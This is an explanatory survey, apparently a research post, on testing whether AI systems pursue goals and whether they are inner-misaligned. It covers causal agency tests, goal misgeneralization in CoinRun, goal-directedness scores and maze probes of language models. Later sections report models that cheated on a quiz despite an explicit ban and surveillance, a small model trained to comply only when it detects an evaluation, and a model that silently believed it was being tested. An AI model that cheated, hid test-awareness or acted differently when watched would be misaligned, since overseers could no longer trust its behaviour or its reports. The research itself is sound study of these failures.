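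Agents that share a utility cause a different problem. Suppose a person and a robot both act to satisfy the person's preferences, which the robot can only infer from what the person does. Because the algorithm groups decisions by the utilities they serve, it wrongly merges the two into one agent. It also misses an agent whose choice affects its own payoff only by changing how someone else decides to act. Both cases break the assumption about separate groups.

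The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. A model of a thermometer might include its blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. With all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if they leave out the readings instead, it becomes the utility that the blueprint serves. Kenton and colleagues find each of these results reasonable in context, since somebody designed the thermometer to get correct readings. In a discussion of the paper, Kenton expected that a coarser model would usually still show whether any agency was present, but had no proof.

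### Frozen policies

If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to describe.

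By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues usually count a training process as an agent but not the frozen policy it produces. The two tests can give opposite results for such a policy. AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests Go moves without searching ahead, clearly counts as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' test, since "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its parameters. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would presumably keep playing for more territory, so it would not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test.

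Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Tom Everitt, a co-author, extends the idea to a spinal reflex, which he sees as reflecting a decision by evolution because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. Everitt also wants an account of "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them. Humans would qualify, but an ant defending its queen probably wouldn't.

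This makes the definition awkward to use for inner misalignment, which is a claim about the trained network. If an experimenter applies the test to the maze-solver's training, the algorithms identify reward as the utility, because changing what earns reward changes the policy that training produces. They do this even if the trained network runs to green arrows. If the experimenter tests only the frozen network, and it doesn't adapt, there is no agent, so there is no utility to compare with the base objective. This inference from the definition suggests that the test can't detect the mismatch in either case.

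However, a network with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour. If it has a memory, it might press "left", see itself move right and correct for this within the same maze. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and borrow Dennett's distinction between systems that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They place language models in the group that learns from others, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. The causal definition as worded in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) fits this view, since it covers systems that would adapt "if they were aware" of the change.

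So the conclusion about frozen policies may not apply to language models, although this too is an inference. Suppose someone tells a language model in a maze that the "left" and "right" commands have been swapped, and it swaps its commands to match. It has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without retraining. On a strict reading, though, the prompt is just another observation, and the model's response to it was already part of its fixed policy. To count the response as adaptation, the experimenter has to treat the model's behaviour after reading the prompt as the decision rule. That is a choice about how to model the system, much like the choice of variables for the thermometer.

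Even then, the goal that the test reveals might come only from the prompt. If the prompt also tells the model to reach the exit, its new moves are evidence that it follows instructions, not that training gave it a goal of its own. A better test would involve a goal that nobody asked the model to pursue. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, the language model sometimes took a detour to pick up a useless key. If it still reached the key after someone told it that the controls were swapped, that would be some evidence that it was steering towards the key rather than repeating familiar moves.

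### Can agents be told apart from everything else?

Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of AI systems, objected that the method works only if someone has already sorted the variables into object-level and mechanism variables. In a physical system, it isn't obvious whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or how accurate an ant's beliefs about a battle must be before they count as a reason for fighting. Carey thought the paper did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

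Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that it arises naturally when a situation repeats. Suppose a gambler plays one slot machine and then chooses again. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on what the first machine paid, which depends on that machine's odds. If the modeller drops the first round's events from the diagram and merges the two rounds, an arrow remains from the odds to the gambler's policy. The arrows between mechanisms therefore summarise learning. This answer works well for gamblers and for mice on ice, but less well for an ant that decides only once whether to fight.

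Another commenter asked how much computation the search would need. Kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow at that rate, but the search as written may also have to try every combination of settings for the remaining variables, which would take far more computation. Everitt was not very concerned about the computation required. He saw the paper's main value as conceptual clarification and called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant".

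One of the paper's examples supports him. Earlier work had proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues noticed that this conclusion depends on where the model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions changes the model's predictions, and therefore what the system recommends. One can see without running the search that, on their definition, such a system is influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

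A more basic doubt comes from research on "as-if" agency, which asks when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it had goals and beliefs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that any deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and an imagined environment. Their construction resembles Shah's. The imagined environment offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as the system follows the policy, but success becomes impossible after the first deviation. A system that never deviates is certain to succeed eventually, while one that deviates at step three has only three chances and fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64.

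In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues write that this calls into question whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in principle in the way "Agents and Devices" proposes. This criticism seems too strong, because Orseau and colleagues already accept that every system fits both descriptions and ask only which fits better. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework can't yet rank one attribution above another. But they show that being optimal for *something* is no evidence of agency, so whether a system counts as an agent depends on which goals and devices the observer considers and how much weight the observer gives them.

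The causal test avoids this construction because the experimenter changes real mechanisms, such as where the cheese is, instead of imagining an environment to suit the behaviour. But a causal definition can still count everything as an agent if it allows any utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as something that responds rationally to a given utility function, and point out that everything does so if the function gives every outcome the same value. They call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour changes between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock, but a system that responds to its surroundings for any reason could still qualify with a constant utility function. Requiring a terminal edge is stricter, because the response also has to disappear when the system's actions no longer make a difference.

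## Testing whether a trained system pursues the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe a real counterpart to the green-arrow maze in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The network earned 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the experimenters put the coin in a random place, the network generally ran past it and continued to the end.

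The coin had some effect on the agent's behavior, since the agent missed it less often than one that couldn't see coins would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The goals "move right" and "go to the end wall" both fit this behaviour, so the experimenters built levels where the network could walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which rules out "go to the end wall".

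Examining the network's internals would have led to the opposite conclusion. Its critic, the part that predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions just left of the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was in view. Anyone who took these values for the network's goal would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in a new environment while its movements there are, on average, more probable given a mixture of possible goals than given a mixture of possible fixed rules. Either high reward or movements that a fixed rule explains better would therefore refute the claim. On a small grid, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% of being an agent to a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location,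 and about 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when started elsewhere.

They ran this calculation on the grid but not on CoinRun. They admit that sensible starting probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. The division into agents and devices also fits awkwardly where several agents act together. They also state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, so CoinRun is not a proven case of inner misalignment in the 2019 sense.

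### Misgeneralization without an inner goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would get it to do the task well. The system must fail at the intended goal, and its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal, which means only that it performs some other task well. The definition explicitly doesn't require the system to represent that goal internally or desire to pursue it.

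The extra condition would matter for a maze-solver that had never learned what an exit looks like without an arrow. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, its run to the arrow would still be goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would be goal misgeneralization only if brief retraining could get the maze-solver to the bare exit. Otherwise, it would be a failure of ability.

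In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

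Another example from Shah and colleagues is less convincing. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before giving an answer. But we could predict the same behaviour, without mentioning a goal, by assuming that Gopher copies the pattern of its ten samples.

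This is hard to avoid because, as Shah argued in 2018, every policy does well at something, even if only at doing what it does. Shah and colleagues therefore require their examples to score almost perfectly on some "non-trivial" task, but they don't define non-trivial. A claim of misgeneralization is easy to refute if somebody names the other goal, such as reaching the end wall in CoinRun, but much harder if they say only that the system has some other goal.

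### Scoring how well a goal predicts actions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

The tester first needs to turn a goal into predictions. A system may pursue a goal well or badly, so for each level of success MEG uses the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form:

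P_β(a | s) = exp(β · EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′, s))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, EU is its expected utility and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets how strongly the goal influences the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. With n available actions, the score is:

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

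The average, E, is over what the system actually does. Where it makes several decisions, the score adds them up.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and heads towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, about 0.69, which makes the predicted chance of heading for the cheese exactly 0.8. Using natural logarithms:

- The goal's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
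- Random choice gives log 0.5 = −0.69.
- The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently getting it, but they mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

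Shah's problem recurs if the goal can refer to the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. The twitching robot, with its three options, would score log 3, or about 1.10, for the goal of twitching. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals only over chosen variables, such as where the system ends up, that exclude its actions.

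If the only variable is whether the robot reaches its charger, its score drops to log 1.5, or about 0.41. The score stays above zero because the goal "avoid the charger" correctly rules out rolling there, but that goal doesn't help predict whether the robot will twitch or stand still.

The choice of variables can also hide a goal. A tester who records only whether a mouse gets cheese will miss that it is looking for water. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't treat a low score as evidence that a system has no goal.

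MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where it is measured, which is a more serious weakness for claims of inner misalignment. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end get the same score as goals. The tester has to move the coin to separate them. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments that change how the environment works, like those of Kenton and colleagues, might separate true goals from ones that match the system's behaviour only in familiar conditions.

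### When the system can recognise a test

Moving the coin is a good test partly because the CoinRun network doesn't detect that it is being tested, as a language model might. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if a system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being evaluated, no finite set of behavioural tests can establish what it would do elsewhere. Passing the tests shows only that the system is one of the policies that behave well under those tests. Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning on examples to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

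The theorem limits what good behaviour can prove. Bad behaviour in a test still refutes the claim that a system always behaves well.

Ability is another complication, since a model that fails at a task may not be able to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, whose co-authors include Shah, try to separate the two. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

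GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly wrong. To test its measuring skill, the experimenters separately ask it for the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate which blocks it would pick with errors of that size. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated choices average 17 cm and the model actually builds a 16 cm tower, it scores 0.5.

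Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025 on eight models, all now well behind the best. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still performed well below its abilities.

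The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore come from a competing goal or from weak goal-directedness in general. A high score doesn't rule out inner misalignment either, because a model with a different goal might still build good towers when asked.

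### Looking inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on grid mazes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with different densities of walls, and compared each move with the best available one. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with denser walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which counts against the idea that the model had merely learned to favour certain directions.

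Arghal and colleagues then used the probes to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it represented. A small neural network, given the model's activity from before it began to reason, correctly identified about 70% to 75% of the squares. It often blurred the locations of the model and the goal over several neighbouring squares. The researchers worked out the best moves on this decoded map and found that, on average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map were accurate. They conclude that many of its failures came from a poor picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

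That conclusion is plausible, but an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves were also optimal more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this is because their method picks a single square for the goal, while the model's own representation is vaguer. The moves fitted the map better when they allowed several candidate squares, but that would happen to some extent with any model.

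They also used probes to decode the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The probe output all its predictions at once, so it couldn't use earlier predictions to make later ones.

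Reading a map from the model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of that activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the positions where the model reads the grid or immediately before it outputs a move. So the map doesn't seem to control the model's behaviour from the place where the probes read it.

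The goal in these experiments also came from the prompt. The model's attraction to the useless key is closer to pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, but the map probes had no label for keys. To support a mechanistic claim that the model wanted the key, researchers would need to find a representation of the key as something to reach and show that removing that representation stopped the detours.

A complete account of how a model works internally would settle such questions, but producing one has become less of a priority at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a shift towards catching misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

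### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better tools would help. They argue that it is hard to decide exactly which goal a system has, and that the same goal can take very different forms inside different systems. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks. A second classifier did no better than chance at identifying from the raw weights which task each had learned.

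This is a weak test of whether goals are detectable. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might be due to the kind of classifier they used. An investigator could also run each network on examples from both tasks, which would probably reveal what it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard were criticising the approach in Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, but that approach starts from behaviour. It tests whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that give rewards only rarely.

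They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse might search for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. In a very similar experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent could be said to have sought the line in training, because the line was the only yellow thing there, but its later choices show that colour mattered more than shape. A defender can accept that the environment partly determines what counts as the goal and still predict which object the agent will choose.

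Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task without representing a particular goal. They take this to mean that searching for internal goals may be futile. But if a proper search found no such representation, it would refute the mechanistic claim about those mice, though not the behavioural one. The mechanistic claim is therefore at least testable.

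Their strongest point may be about settings with several agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. This is an obstacle to scoring AI systems that work with people and with each other, although a quantity can be objective even if it is impractical to calculate.

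Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching systems in realistic simulations instead of trying to measure their goals, though they admit that simulations may go out of date as people use AI in new ways. They are also open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. This concession gives someone defending such measures most of what they need. Someone who claims that the CoinRun network's goal is to move right has to state which goals they are comparing and in which levels. Once they do, the answer doesn't depend on who is watching.

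### Do models that cheat want to succeed at any cost?

In *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, Ivanov (2025) gave seven models a quiz that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to answer every question correctly, forbade cheating and warned them that they were under surveillance. Each model took the quiz 25 times. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of its runs and OpenAI's o3 in 4, while the others rarely or never did. Ivanov writes that this can be interpreted as evidence of a mesa-objective to "succeed at tasks by any means necessary".

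Inner misalignment also requires the model's goal to differ from the base objective, which Ivanov describes as being helpful and completing tasks successfully. If training rewarded any answer that passed an automatic check, however the model got it, then training selected for succeeding by any means. The fault would lie in the reward, which is a problem of outer alignment. Running the quiz transcripts through the original grading system would help to settle this. If cheating earned high marks, the claim of inner misalignment would fail even if the models had the goal that Ivanov suggests.

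If the claim is about behaviour, it implies that a model won't stop while it can see a way to pass. But Ivanov reports runs in which a model found the accepted answers, then said the quiz was impossible and conceded. Those runs count against the "by any means" part of the claim, but not against a weaker tendency to put success ahead of rules.

The models may instead have been following one instruction at the expense of another, since the prompt began by telling them that their goal was to answer all the questions correctly. An experimenter could test this by giving the same quiz and telling the model that its goal is to follow the rules, whatever its score. If o4-mini then stopped cheating, an overriding goal of success would be a poor explanation. The models may also have no consistent goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes this as a "hot mess", in which a model takes nonsensical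 actions that don't further any goal. Cheating attempts that often had no prospect of improving the score would be evidence for this.

Runs without misbehavior would be weaker evidence, because a model might behave well only when it suspects an evaluation. Ivanov says that the quiz looks like a test and that the models were aware of this.

Testing the causal reading requires changing what cheating achieves. Suppose the model learns that a person will check every answer by hand, so tampering can't produce a pass. If the model is pursuing success, it should stop tampering. If it tampers just as often, that is evidence against the claim, though the experimenter would have to make sure that the model had understood the change. Ivanov used a single set-up, so the results don't test the causal reading.

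On the mechanistic reading, the model must represent success at the task and use that representation to choose what to do. In the 2019 sense, it must also search for actions that score well by that representation. Newer tools could help find candidate representations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

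A description that mentioned passing the quiz at any cost would still need testing, because training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being faithful. Investigators would have to suppress the representation and check whether the model stopped cheating but could still understand the quiz. If the model kept cheating whatever they did to the representation, they could rule out that candidate. Running this test on o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro requires access to their internals, and Ivanov's evidence consists of logs of what the models did.
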